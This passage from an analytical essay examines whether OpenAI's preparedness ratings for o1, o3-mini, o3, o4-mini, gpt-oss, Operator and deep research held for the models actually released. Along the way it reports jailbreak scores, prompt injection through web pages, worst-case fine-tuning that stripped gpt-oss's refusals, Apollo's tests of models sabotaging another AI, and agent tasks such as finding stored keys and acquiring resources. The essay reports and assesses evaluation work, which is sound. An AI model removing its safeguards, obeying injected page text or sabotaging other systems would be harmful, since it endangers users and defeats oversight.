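| o1-2024-12-17 | None; a footnote excludes it and any later update |

The preparedness tests also used the pre-mitigation model, and OpenAI does not give a date for that version. The table also simplifies the red teaming, because elsewhere in the card OpenAI says outside testers had "various snapshots" of o1 between October and early December.

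The amendment shows that OpenAI ran the harder refusal tests on the released o1 model. The scores are the same in both versions of the card, so OpenAI had not rerun the tests in the meantime. This reveals another mistake in thezvi's article, which attributed o1's lack of progress on those tests to OpenAI having tested the wrong checkpoint. He could hardly have known which model was tested from the original card.

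OpenAI says in the o1 card that its original evaluation of o1-preview also used a near-final checkpoint. The o1-preview results in the o1 card come from the final checkpoint, so readers who compared the two models' preparedness scores were comparing a finished o1-preview with an unfinished o1.

Once ChatGPT had switched to the December update, the amended card would no longer cover the version people were using as o1. When it announced the update, OpenAI said the new version maintained "the frontier capabilities we evaluated in our o1 System Card". For customers, this means the model has not become worse, but to keep a safety rating, OpenAI would need to show that it had not become much more capable. OpenAI did not claim this in the footnote it added two days later.

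### Whether the old results still applied

OpenAI argued that the preparedness results applied to the 5 December release because the base model had stayed the same and training after the near-final checkpoint had brought only "incremental" improvements in following formats and instructions. It therefore "determined that prior frontier testing results are applicable", but published no before-and-after scores to support this.

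But OpenAI had given weaker instruction following as the main reason for o1's lower hacking scores. If that explanation is right, the later training improved what had been lowering the score, so the released model should do better on the same test. OpenAI can't easily claim both that instruction following explains most of a 12-point gap in hacking scores and that improving it makes no difference to a hacking result.

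The later training may well have taught o1 nothing new about hacking and only made its existing skill easier to use. OpenAI could argue that the danger was therefore the same, since a determined attacker could have got around the problem with better prompts or a better harness. But the rating was based on what OpenAI's testers got the model to do, and by OpenAI's own account they had not got around the problem. Following instructions and formats is also a large part of a model's ability to do tasks with tools.

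The best available measurement comes from SWE-bench Verified. The near-final o1 scored 40.9% in the card, and the new version scored 48.9% in OpenAI's announcement of 17 December. Both list o1-preview at 41.3%, which suggests that OpenAI used the same method, although it may have copied the older number. With 500 tasks, each o1 score has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and the difference between them has a standard error of about 3.1 points if the two runs were independent. The gain of 8 points is about 2.5 times that, so it is probably not just noise. It is unknown how much of the gain was already present by 5 December.

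Some of the gain may come from better formatting. OpenAI ran this test with Agentless, an open-source harness that gives the model five tries to write a patch. If none is valid, the problem counts as unsolved. A model that learns to write patches in the correct format will therefore score higher even if it understands software no better. Such a model is also more useful to anyone who wants to automate software work, including people with bad intentions.

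The December update also let developers connect o1 to outside software through function calling. OpenAI had used Agentless because the version of o1 it tested did not support tools for running code or editing files. With function calling, developers could build the kind of tool harness that the card had treated as unavailable.

How much post-training changes a score depends heavily on the kind of test. On a test of correcting mistakes in published laboratory protocols, pre-mitigation o1 beat GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, by 6 points, and post-mitigation o1 beat it by 8. But when OpenAI used its own harness to test whether models could find a particular virus genome in a public database, the pre-mitigation o1-preview failed all ten runs and the safety-trained, post-mitigation version succeeded every time. This task is too small to be much evidence about danger, but it shows that post-training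 can greatly change how well a model does on a task that requires using tools. Results from an earlier checkpoint are therefore more likely to hold for a later one on written questions than on agentic tasks, which the hacking and autonomy tests rely on heavily.

More training doesn't always raise scores. On SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand short factual questions, the 5 December release answered 47% correctly and the 17 December version 42.6%. The test settings may have differed, but the lower score is another reason to measure an update's effect instead of assuming it.

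Whether OpenAI was right therefore depends on the category:

- In chemistry and biology, the case for the transfer is good. OpenAI's reason for stopping at Medium was that non-experts lack hands-on laboratory skills, which better instruction following doesn't give them. Outside experts had also tried 34 scenarios for designing new threats with the pre-mitigation model and rated 22 of them Medium, 12 Low and none higher.
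- In cybersecurity, closing the gap with o1-preview would have brought o1 level with a model that OpenAI also rated Low. o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model that OpenAI released about eight weeks after o1, solved 21% of both the collegiate and the professional challenges and was still Low. So o1 probably had room for some improvement.
- In model autonomy, the Low rating is doubtful. OpenAI raised o3-mini to Medium in this category, citing SWE-bench Verified in particular. In the o3-mini card, OpenAI (2025) reports 39% for the launch version of o3-mini with Agentless and 48% for o1, presumably the December update given how close that is to 48.9%. o3-mini's best result was 61%, with an internal tool harness. The card has no result for o1 with that harness.

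If o1 beat o3-mini under the same conditions, it may well have deserved the same Medium rating, as thezvi had suspected. That rating would not have stopped the release, because the beta allowed OpenAI to deploy Medium models and o1 was already Medium overall. Nothing in the results suggests that o1 was High in any category. OpenAI's conclusion that the old results were "applicable" was probably right for the decision to release o1, but OpenAI had not shown that all four ratings still held.

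OpenAI could have settled most of this by rerunning the automated tests on the released weights. In the beta framework, it promised to run its pre-mitigation tests often enough to catch any non-trivial change in capability, and a gain of 8 points on one of its autonomy tests looks non-trivial.

### What changed with o3-mini

OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January 2025, and this time the system card had a section on the scope of testing from the start. OpenAI again listed a near-final checkpoint and the launched one, and said they differed by small post-training improvements on the same base model. But it had used the near-final checkpoint only for red teaming and two persuasion studies, and judged that the risk recommendations based on those tests "remain valid". OpenAI said that "all other evaluations are on the final model".

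Both persuasion studies needed human participants. In one, people rated arguments by the model and by users of a Reddit forum where posters invite others to change their minds, and OpenAI collected 3,000 such ratings. In the other, people read pairs of political messages and chose the more persuasive one. Repeating these studies after every late change in training would take time and money, so accepting a slightly older checkpoint for them is sensible, particularly since OpenAI named them. But most of the preparedness tests that OpenAI ran on the near-final o1 rather than the final version were automated, and the o3-mini card shows that OpenAI could run such tests on the final weights.

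The sentence about "all other evaluations" isn't quite accurate, though. In the section on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI says the 61% result came from a non-final checkpoint that "differs slightly" from the launch version. This result was the strongest on the test OpenAI cited for o3-mini's Medium rating in autonomy. The error matters less than it would have for o1, because here OpenAI used an earlier checkpoint to support a higher rating.

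The o3-mini card also used the near-final o1 for comparison. OpenAI copied the earlier models' hacking scores, including o1's, from its previous cards instead of rerunning the tests. It warned that the challenges had changed slightly and that the old scores were for reference only, but it didn't say that o1's came from an unfinished model. If the finished o1 would have scored higher, the comparison overstates o3-mini's lead in hacking. In the conclusion, OpenAI wrote that o3-mini, "like OpenAI o1", was Medium, applying the rating to o1 by name, regardless of which version a customer was using.

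### Testing time and fine-tuned versions in 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days (Semafor, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). Its report relied on eight people familiar with the matter (Investing.com, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Evaluators sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, and a current tester called the change reckless (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*).

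Even when testing time is short, OpenAI can run automated tests on the final weights within days if it has the tests ready, but some studies take longer. For both o1 and o3-mini, biology experts worked with the model for a week to see how much it helped them answer questions about biological threats. If OpenAI finalizes the weights less than a week before release, it has to delay the release, drop such a study or run it on an earlier checkpoint. So if the reports of shorter testing are right, OpenAI has more reason to test a near-final checkpoint and less time to check whether the final model differs from it.

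A few days after the report, OpenAI published version 2 of the Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, criticised it for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. Testing only the original model can miss a more capable version that someone makes by training it further, just as testing a near-final checkpoint can miss a more capable final model.

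Fine-tuning the model before testing it could also have made OpenAI's claim about o1 much stronger. If testers had first trained the near-final checkpoint to use the hacking tools correctly, the later improvement in instruction following would have mattered much less, because the tested model would already have had that skill. Without such fine-tuning, OpenAI would need to either test the final version or allow a wider margin for late improvements.

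When a journalist asked about the Financial Times story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the new Framework (version 2). But it doesn't require OpenAI to name the checkpoint behind each result, though OpenAI did so for o1 on 19 December and for o3-mini in January. A future card could arguably comply with as little detail as the original o1 card, whose only warning about the preparedness results was a sentence on page 15.

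## o3-mini and gpt-oss: small models and fine-tuned descendants

OpenAI's rating of a large model doesn't necessarily hold for a smaller one. Any model weaker than one rated below High is also below High, but a small model can be better than a large one at something dangerous, even though small models usually do worse on tests. In January 2025 OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group rated o3-mini Medium for model autonomy, a level no earlier OpenAI model had reached. The larger o1, released eight weeks before, was rated Low in the same category.

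### The scores behind o3-mini's rating

OpenAI attributed the higher rating to better coding and research engineering. The main evidence was o3-mini's 61% on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI had not reported testing o1 with the same harness, so the score doesn't show that the smaller model outperformed o1.

o3-mini did lead on some other tests. One used questions from OpenAI's interviews for research engineers, and o3-mini solved 92% of the 18 coding problems, more than any o1 model. It tied with o1 on the 97 multiple-choice questions. OpenAI cautioned that interview questions take about an hour, whereas real machine-learning research takes from a month to more than a year.

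On tests closer to real research, o3-mini did worse than older models. It was more than 10 points behind o1-preview on MLE-bench when both had ten attempts. It scored 0% on a test of reproducing code changes that OpenAI employees had made to the company's own software. OpenAI suspected that the model was bad at following instructions and confused about tool formats, since it kept calling a command-line tool that didn't exist, even after repeated corrections. OpenAI rated o3-mini no higher than Medium because of its weak results on realistic research tasks. But a 0% that comes partly from calling the wrong tool is weak evidence of poor research ability, much as o1's low hacking scores were weak evidence that it was bad at hacking.

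A newer small model can outperform an older large one because capability doesn't depend only on size. A large model can store more facts from its training data, but skill at writing and debugging code also depends heavily on later reinforcement learning, which a developer can improve without making the model bigger. OpenAI described o3-mini as "particularly effective at coding".

The scores mostly fit this explanation. On PersonQA, which asks factual questions about people, o3-mini answered 21.7% correctly, against 47% for o1 in a later card. o3-mini also scored lower than o1 on virology troubleshooting (53% to 59%) and did about 10% worse on expert questions about nuclear and radiological threats. One biology test was an exception. When 46 biology experts compared the models' answers on biological threats with those of human experts, the pre-mitigation o3-mini did better than the pre-mitigation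 o1 on accuracy, clarity and ease of execution. So a model's smaller size is some reason to expect lower scores on tests that depend on knowing many facts, but a poor reason to expect them on tests that depend on coding or using tools.

### o3 and o4-mini in one system card

On 16 April 2025 OpenAI released o3 and the smaller o4-mini together. In their joint system card, the first under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2025) reported a single finding that neither model reached High in any Tracked Category. These are some of the scores for the two models:

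| Test | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Collegiate hacking challenges, 12 attempts | 68% | 55% |
| Professional hacking challenges, 12 attempts | 59% | 41% |
| Avoiding detection by security systems (Pattern Labs) | 51% | 51% |
| Simulated network attacks (Pattern Labs) | 29% | 25% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities (Pattern Labs) | 29% | 34% |
| Reproducing OpenAI's code changes | 44% | 39% |
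| PaperBench | 18% | 24% |
| Length of task completed half the time (METR) | about 1 h 30 min | about 1 h 15 min |

Pattern Labs is an outside security company. PaperBench tests whether a model can reproduce published machine-learning research from scratch. METR tested earlier checkpoints of both models.

o3 was ahead on most of these tests, as one would expect from the larger model, but o4-mini led on PaperBench and on finding vulnerabilities. The second lead may be chance. Pattern Labs had 36 challenges, and each model solved 23 of them: o3 did better on the easy ones and o4-mini on those of medium difficulty, while neither solved a hard one. PaperBench is harder to dismiss because OpenAI used it to measure AI self-improvement, one of the three Tracked Categories. If OpenAI had tested only o3 and treated its score as a ceiling for o4-mini, it would have been 6 points too low.

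The gap between the models varied a lot, even within one category. On SWE-Lancer, a set of real freelance software jobs with their actual prices, o4-mini earned $56,375 for writing code but at most $14,250 for choosing between other people's proposals, far less than any other model earned on that task. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, measured how well o3 and o4-mini could sabotage another AI system when told to. o3 averaged 0.58 and o4-mini 0.17, although some o3 tests produced no results and some tests had only one attempt.

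The joint finding rests on separate evidence for each model. OpenAI ran a final set of automated tests on both launch candidates and also tested "helpful-only" versions of both, which it had trained to answer even unsafe requests. Outside evaluators also had access to both models. But OpenAI didn't publish separate reasoning for each one. It wrote one summary for the pair in each category and gave some of the biology scores only as charts.

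This matters most in biology, where OpenAI wrote that several tests showed its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known threats, the threshold for High. The two models probably weren't equally close. On ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find the error in a laboratory procedure, only the helpful-only o3 with a browser beat the median expert score of 42%. A browser also added 7 points to o3's score on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and nothing to o4-mini's. The shared finding of "not High" doesn't show how far each model was from the threshold, which a reader needs to know to apply the finding to a successor.

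Lineage, meaning descent from an already tested model or series, would also have been a poor guide to o4-mini's scores. On a test of reproducing OpenAI's code changes, o3-mini scored 0% and, eleven weeks later, o4-mini scored 39%. OpenAI credited better instruction following and tool use. It had also fixed a grading fault in the test, but o3-mini's score already included that fix, so it can't explain the jump.

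### GPT-4.1, released without a system card

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers without a system card two days before it released o3 and o4-mini. A spokesperson said GPT-4.1 would not get one because it was "not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). OpenAI also said that GPT-4.1 was better than some of its existing models at some tasks, especially programming.

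Some AI researchers accused OpenAI of lowering its transparency standards. According to *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*, the company replied that GPT-4.1, although faster and better than GPT-4o, introduced no "new modalities or ways of interacting with the model". By then OpenAI was adding GPT-4.1 mini to ChatGPT for free and paying users, so a model without a published rating was about to reach far more people.

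Outside tests of GPT-4.1 mostly measured whether it refuses harmful requests. CyberScoop reported that SplxAI, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, found the model three times as likely as its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow intentional misuse. VentureBeat reported that it scored 0.23 on StrongReject, a jailbreak test, below o3 and even GPT-4o-mini, but 0.96 on jailbreaks written by people. These results can't show how close the model was to High, although weak refusals make that more important to know.

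OpenAI published no card for GPT-4.1, in effect arguing that it didn't need one because more capable models had been tested. That may well be right, since OpenAI found o3 below High, and GPT-4.1 was below High too if it was weaker than o3 in every Tracked Category. But "not a frontier model" describes a model's general level, while OpenAI gives ratings by category, and a model that is weaker overall can still be stronger on a particular test, as o4-mini was on PaperBench. Programming, where OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1's gains, is relevant to cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A few scores from the usual automated tests would have been enough to check the argument.

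OpenAI may have run such tests without publishing them, but a model without a published rating hasn't been shown to be "not High". Readers also can't tell how close it was to the High threshold, which would help them judge its successors. OpenAI later listed GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest of the family, as the predecessor of GPT-5's nano model, so that line of models begins with one that has no published rating.

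### gpt-oss and the worst-case fine-tuning study

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which have about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). Anyone can download these models and train them further. If OpenAI discovers a danger in a model on its own servers, it can add safeguards or cut off users, but it can't do either once people have the weights. A "not High" rating for gpt-oss therefore has to hold for every descendant anyone might make, including those made to cause harm. Footnote 6 of version 2, which says by default that fine-tuned versions ordinarily need no additional measures, would not help establish this.

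The ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b stayed below the indicative thresholds in all three categories, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI then tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, until it almost never refused. They then trained it further in the two categories where High seemed possible. For biology, the model learned to search the web and practised on specialist material, and for cybersecurity, it practised on 264 hacking challenges.

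The imagined attacker has strong technical skills, can collect specialist data and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but can't build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI's researchers used the company's own best training methods, which few attackers could match. Their baselines were o3 and three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

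Testing only the released version of gpt-oss-120b would have missed what the model could do after fine-tuning. The released version scored zero on long questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the human expert baseline of about 20%.

On the other biology tests, Wallace and colleagues found the fine-tuned model one point ahead of o3 on tacit knowledge and behind it on the rest. It also scored below the experts at correcting laboratory procedures, even after extra training on that task. Fine-tuning barely improved the model's hacking. It came within 3 points of o3 on the professional challenges, but its gain over the original model was within the margin of error. No model could complete a start-to-finish attack on any of the five simulated networks without hints.

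The Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in either category. Much of the argument relies on a comparison with o3, which OpenAI had found to be below High. The fine-tuned model was mostly no better than o3. This argument applies a finding about one model to another of a different size, but it is much stronger than an argument from size alone because it uses measurements of both models.

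In biology, however, a model about as good as o3 may be only just below the High threshold. OpenAI described o3 as on the cusp of High in April, and by July it was treating another product, ChatGPT agent, as High. The conclusion that the fine-tuned model did not reach High therefore depends heavily on the tests of correcting laboratory procedures, because the model did well on most of the others. It scored below the median expert on ProtocolQA, and below the 80th-percentile expert score of 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench, a new test that uses unpublished procedures.

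In cybersecurity the margin looks wider, but the reasons for the model's failures are a little worrying. Wallace and colleagues found that most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up too early on promising approaches. They thought this explained why hacking practice helped so little, since the model had already been trained extensively in general skills. But OpenAI had just greatly improved those same skills between o3-mini and o4-mini, so someone with better general training methods might get further than someone who trains the model on more hacking.

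The study can't prove that no descendant will ever reach High. OpenAI made a few descendants and argued that nobody else was likely to do much better. Several things could weaken this argument:

- The training data was fairly small and had gaps. It included no previously unknown flaws in real software, for example.
- The harnesses were simple. More elaborate ones, or combinations with other models, might raise the scores.
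- Further pre-training could restore biological knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out of the original data. OpenAI's o4-mini, which had not had the same filtering, did no better on biology after similar fine-tuning, which suggests that there is no quick gain here, but the researchers didn't try it.
- An attacker can simply try more often. The researchers estimated that it would take 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. That could be feasible for someone searching open-source code for flaws, though much less so for someone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

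OpenAI tested some other ways to improve the hacking model's results, such as having it choose the best of several possible next steps, and none added more than 4 points. It didn't do the domain training for AI self-improvement because it thought the model was far from High and unlikely to get there with a little extra training. The claim about descendants is therefore mostly a judgment for that category.

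Like o1's preparedness tests, the study used a near-final checkpoint, but the researchers then trained it much further in the relevant areas.

OpenAI also asked whether the release would make dangerous biological capabilities more available than they already were. On most tests, it found another open model at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b. The comparison probably understates the other models' capabilities, because the researchers fine-tuned only their own. It is evidence about how much one more release adds, not about whether gpt-oss is High. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could eventually reach High or Critical.

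### What the outside reviewers could change

OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the fine-tuning method. They received an early draft and unpublished details of the data, and had a one-hour question session with the researchers. The reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as most urgent.

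OpenAI made some substantial changes, adding training data on correcting laboratory procedures, replacing an outdated virology test and introducing TroubleshootingBench, whose questions a model couldn't have seen online. It also reran o3 on ProtocolQA with certain websites blocked. In the new results, every model scored below the median expert, including o3. In April, the helpful-only version of o3 had scored above the median expert when it had a browser, so that earlier result may have come partly from answers the model found on the web.

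OpenAI rejected three urgent recommendations. One was to stop using ProtocolQA for the thresholds, because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it as a "unique safety signal". This mattered because ProtocolQA was one of the few biology tests on which the fine-tuned model clearly fell short of experts. The TroubleshootingBench results also suggest a shortfall, which makes the choice easier to defend. The other two recommendations were to apply a stronger harness to all the tests, from which OpenAI expected little gain, and to calculate how much an open model could add by answering questions that closed models refuse.

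METR (2025) reported that it had made 17 recommendations and described the scope of its review as "intentionally narrow". A proposal was in scope only if it concerned catastrophic risk, would improve the tests or how well they drew out the model's abilities, and was feasible within 14 business days with data OpenAI could get. A proposal for several months of attacks by an independent team would therefore have been out of scope. SecureBio also tested the fine-tuned model itself. In the paper, the model performed about as well as o3 on average in SecureBio's automated tests. In the model card, which also covers SecureBio's manual testing and longer tasks, OpenAI says the model remained below o3 in "overall reliability and depth".

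### Whether OpenAI tested the 20-billion-parameter model

OpenAI seems to have inferred the finding for gpt-oss-20b from the larger model, at least for fine-tuning. In the model card, it names only gpt-oss-120b when it describes the preparedness tests, the malicious fine-tuning and the Safety Advisory Group's conclusion. Wallace and colleagues say they focused on the "more capable" model, which they call simply "gpt-oss". In the model card's section on AI self-improvement, OpenAI refers to "the gpt-oss models", which could include the smaller one, but it gives no separate finding for gpt-oss-20b.

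OpenAI did publish ordinary benchmark scores for both, which make it possible to check the inference. With both models at their highest reasoning setting:

| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 16.8% | 6.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), no tools | 80.1% | 71.5% |
| HealthBench (health conversations) | 57.6% | 42.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 62.4% | 60.7% |
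| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), with tools | 97.9% | 98.7% |

As with o3-mini, the small model knows much less than the large one but is nearly as good at software and mathematics. At the medium reasoning setting, the 20b scored slightly higher than the 120b on SWE-bench Verified, with 53.2% to 52.6%. There is therefore a good case for applying the 120b's result to the 20b in biology, where the 20b starts with less knowledge. Its smaller size is much weaker evidence in cybersecurity and self-improvement, where the conclusion depends more on how far the 120b was from High. In cybersecurity, even the fine-tuned 120b solved none of the simulated networks without hints, so the 20b was probably below High too.

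The inference still doesn't account for how each model responds to malicious training. The released models' benchmark scores don't show whether the gap between them would remain after such training. More people can also use the smaller model. It took almost ten times less compute to train than the larger one and can run with 16 gigabytes of memory, so an attacker could run more training experiments and make more attempts at each task. Running a short version of the fine-tuning study on gpt-oss-20b would have answered the question at a fraction of the original study's cost.

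In October 2025 OpenAI released its own fine-tuned descendants of gpt-oss, in both sizes. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes them as models that sort content according to a safety policy written by the developer. Training a model to classify text is unlikely to make it better at biology or hacking, and OpenAI had already trained the 120b much harder for both. The study therefore directly supports the finding for the larger gpt-oss-safeguard. Relying on the study alone for the smaller one requires two inferences, from the 120b to the 20b and from the 20b to its descendant.

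## Deep research, Operator and ChatGPT agent: adding a browser and a computer

Connecting a model to a browser or a computer can make it more useful to an attacker, even without further training. Under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, a major new feature may call for a new assessment. Between January and July 2025 OpenAI released several products that gave a model this kind of access, and each time it had to decide which existing ratings still held and which tests to rerun. These cases are hard to judge because OpenAI usually also changed the weights by training the model to use its new tools, so a higher score can come from the training, the tools or both.

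### The argument for letting o3-mini search the web

When OpenAI released o3-mini in January 2025, it planned to let the model search the internet and summarise the results for ChatGPT users. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it expected o3-mini to do this safely, "especially given its performance on the jailbreak and instruction hierarchy evals".

The jailbreak tests measure how well the model's refusals withstand attempts to bypass them. The instruction-hierarchy tests measure whether, when instructions conflict, the model puts OpenAI's system message above the developer's message and the developer's above the user's. Both test safeguards. A preparedness rating is about capability, and neither set of tests measures how much more someone could do with o3-mini once it can search.

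Search could matter a lot for a small model, because it can supply facts the model doesn't know. o3-mini had answered only about 22% of the PersonQA questions correctly. Deep research, which could browse, answered 86% correctly, according to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025). It is also a stronger model than o3-mini, so browsing doesn't explain the whole difference. But if a model's rating depends on its lack of knowledge, the rating probably won't hold once the model can search the web.

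The results OpenAI cited were mixed even as evidence about safeguards. o3-mini did better than GPT-4o on the StrongReject jailbreak test, scoring 0.73 against 0.37. But on the three tests with directly conflicting messages, it tied with GPT-4o on one and did slightly worse on two. None of the three tests involved a web page, so they didn't cover the main new danger of search, which is prompt injection, where someone hides instructions for the model in a page it reads. A model could correctly prioritize instructions from OpenAI, developers and users and still obey a malicious page.

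The same card contains somewhat better evidence, which OpenAI didn't mention in the passage on search. Outside testers compared o3-mini, o1 and GPT-4o in an interface where all three could browse and run code, and a model browsed in 19.5% of the testers' attempts. The testers found o3-mini about as safe as o1. This comparison included browsing, but it used a near-final checkpoint and again measured how safe the answers were rather than what the model could do if it stopped refusing.

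### The same laboratory tasks in two harnesses

The o1 card has a small experiment that shows how much the tools can matter. OpenAI gave several models tasks that a laboratory assistant might do on a computer, such as finding a virus genome in a public database and placing an order with a DNA supplier. It used its own harnesses and also a browser harness from Ranger, a software-testing company. The safety-trained versions succeeded this often:

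| Model | Harness | Genome look-up | DNA order |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | OpenAI's | 83% | 0% |
| o1 | Ranger's browser | 17% | 0% |
| o1-preview | OpenAI's | 100% | 0% |
| o1-preview | Ranger's browser | 0% | 10% |
| o1-mini | OpenAI's | 0% | 0% |
| o1-mini | Ranger's browser | 0% | 100% |

How these models ranked depended on the harness and the task. Of these models, only o1-mini, the smallest, could reliably place the order, and only with the browser. With the browser, the older GPT-4 Turbo also placed the order every time, and it was the only model to succeed at all on a third task, predicting a protein's structure.

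The numbers are rough. OpenAI describes them as success rates over ten runs, but no number of successes in ten gives 83% or 17%, whereas five and one successes in six would. If OpenAI ran o1 six times in each harness, a gap that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The gap for o1-preview, from 100% to 0%, is much harder to attribute to chance.

OpenAI concluded that its models could not yet automate this kind of biological work, which seems right for any of these combinations. But a "not High" finding from one harness is weak evidence about another, and someone with both can use whichever works better for each step.

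### Operator: two ratings inherited and two tested

Operator, which OpenAI released in January 2025 as a research preview, carries out tasks on websites for a user. It looks at screenshots and uses a mouse pointer and keyboard, as a person would. OpenAI trained it from the GPT-4o base model. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) gives it these ratings under the beta framework:

| Category | Rating | Basis |
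|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Medium | Inherited from GPT-4o |
| Cybersecurity | Low | Inherited from GPT-4o |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Low | One test adapted for Operator |
| Model autonomy | Low | One test adapted for Operator |

OpenAI reasoned that Operator's only new frontier capability was visual browsing with a keyboard and cursor. It picked the two tests that computer use "could plausibly impact" and ran them on a version without safety measures. This is much better than the argument about o3-mini, because OpenAI started from what the new tool adds and chose capability tests to match.

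The premise is slightly too simple, though, because there was a second change. OpenAI had also used reinforcement learning to teach Operator reasoning and error correction. The same general method had produced o1, which OpenAI rated Medium for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, while it rated GPT-4o Low. Operator's training was for using computers, so it may have added little to its other capabilities.

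Persuasion is the weaker of the two inherited ratings. A month later, OpenAI wrote in the deep research card that real persuasion risks depend not only on the text but also on how someone personalises it, distributes it at scale and repeats it over time. An agent that can read websites and send emails could help with all three. Rerunning the old persuasion tests on Operator would probably have revealed nothing, since they mostly measured the text or a conversation. Inheriting the score was therefore reasonable, but the score didn't cover the browser's effect on persuasion risk.

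The cybersecurity rating is easier to defend, partly because of OpenAI's tests for a separate category, autonomy. OpenAI gave Operator a full desktop computer and tasks that a model might need to do to acquire resources or run a copy of a model. Operator was poor at editing code and using a terminal. It never found an access key stored in the computer's files, while GPT-4o found it in 32% of attempts. It created a Bitcoin wallet in 10% of attempts, against 86% for GPT-4o. A model this weak with files and terminals is unlikely to be better than GPT-4o at hacking through the same interface.

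Much of the trouble came from the interface. Operator tended to read long strings such as access keys off the screen and retype them with mistakes, instead of copying and pasting. The same problem appeared in the biology test's genome task, where Operator reached the right page in all ten attempts but answered incorrectly every time because it misread or miscounted the letters. But it completed the DNA-ordering task ten times out of ten, which o1 had never done.

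More detailed prompts also made a large difference on some of the autonomy tasks:

| Task | Ordinary prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Rent a cloud computer with a graphics processor | 60% | 80% |
| Start a server from a prepared software package | 0% | 90% |
| Set up access to OpenAI's models with a key provided | 20% | 80% |
| Run a language model from a prepared package | 0% | 0% |

Only the first and last of these were main tasks; the others were smaller steps. For a rating above Low, OpenAI required a score above 10% on all three main tasks. Operator scored zero on two of them even with detailed prompts, so its rating follows from the rule. But the rating is for a model working through screenshots, and it would be a mistake to apply it to the same weights with a proper terminal.

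OpenAI bases the Low rating on an overall success rate of 1% in the biology test, which is hard to reconcile with the three tasks it describes as representative. Those had 12 successes in 30 attempts, or 40%. For both figures to be right, the full set would need about 80 tasks or more with almost no other successes, unless OpenAI calculated the overall rate differently. Low was probably still correct because the tasks are simple, but readers can't reproduce the 1% figure.

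### Replacing the model inside Operator

In May 2025 OpenAI replaced the GPT-4o-based model in Operator with one based on o3. The version for developers stayed on GPT-4o, so the same agent ran on two models with separate ratings. In an addendum to the o3 and o4-mini system card, OpenAI (2025) says o3 Operator inherits "Below High" from o3 in all three Tracked Categories of version 2 of the Preparedness Framework.

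OpenAI gave three reasons. The model had little training beyond o3's, and the added training included data on refusals and on when to ask the user for confirmation. It had no native access to a terminal or coding environment. And OpenAI had checked that it did worse than o3 on biological capability tests.

The transfer from o3 is more convincing than the one from GPT-4o because o3 could already search the web and run Python code while reasoning, as OpenAI explained when it released the model. o3 Operator gained a mouse and keyboard but lost its direct way of running code. If o3 was below High with more direct tools, o3 Operator probably was too.

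Even without a native terminal, however, Operator can use its browser to run code on other people's servers. One task in the January biology test required it to run a protein-prediction program in an online notebook, a web page that executes code. The GPT-4o version succeeded in two of ten attempts. A stronger model could presumably succeed more often and also rent a computer online.

The biology check is the most useful part of the argument, because a month earlier OpenAI had described its models as on the cusp of High in that category. But OpenAI published no scores and did not say whether it tested a version without refusal training. If the tested model had learned to refuse more often, it could score lower than o3 on questions about pathogens without being less capable. OpenAI reported no new capability tests for cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. Footnote 6 of version 2 probably did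 not require them, because o3 was below High and the extra training was small.

### Deep research and answers found online

Deep research is an agent in ChatGPT that searches the web in many steps and writes a report with citations. OpenAI built it on an early version of o3 optimised for browsing and trained it with reinforcement learning on research tasks. The agent can also run Python code, but the code has no direct access to the internet.

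OpenAI released deep research to ChatGPT Pro subscribers earlier in February 2025 and published the system card on 25 February, as it prepared to widen access. OpenAI says it ran preparedness evaluations before the first launch and tested selected risks further before the wider one, but it doesn't say which results came from which round. The Safety Advisory Group rated deep research Medium in all four categories of the beta Preparedness Framework, including the first Medium that any OpenAI model had received in cybersecurity. Pro subscribers were therefore using the product before that rating was public.

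The testing itself was the most careful that OpenAI had yet done on the effect of a browser. It ran many of the tests both ways, on a version without safety training and on the final launched model. The launched model scored as follows:

| Test | Without browser | With browser |
|---|---|---|
| High-school hacking challenges, 12 attempts | 82% | 92% |
| Collegiate hacking challenges, 12 attempts | 55% | 91% |
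| Professional hacking challenges, 12 attempts | 47% | 70% |
| Multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology | 87% | 90% |
| ProtocolQA (errors in laboratory procedures) | 27% | 28% |
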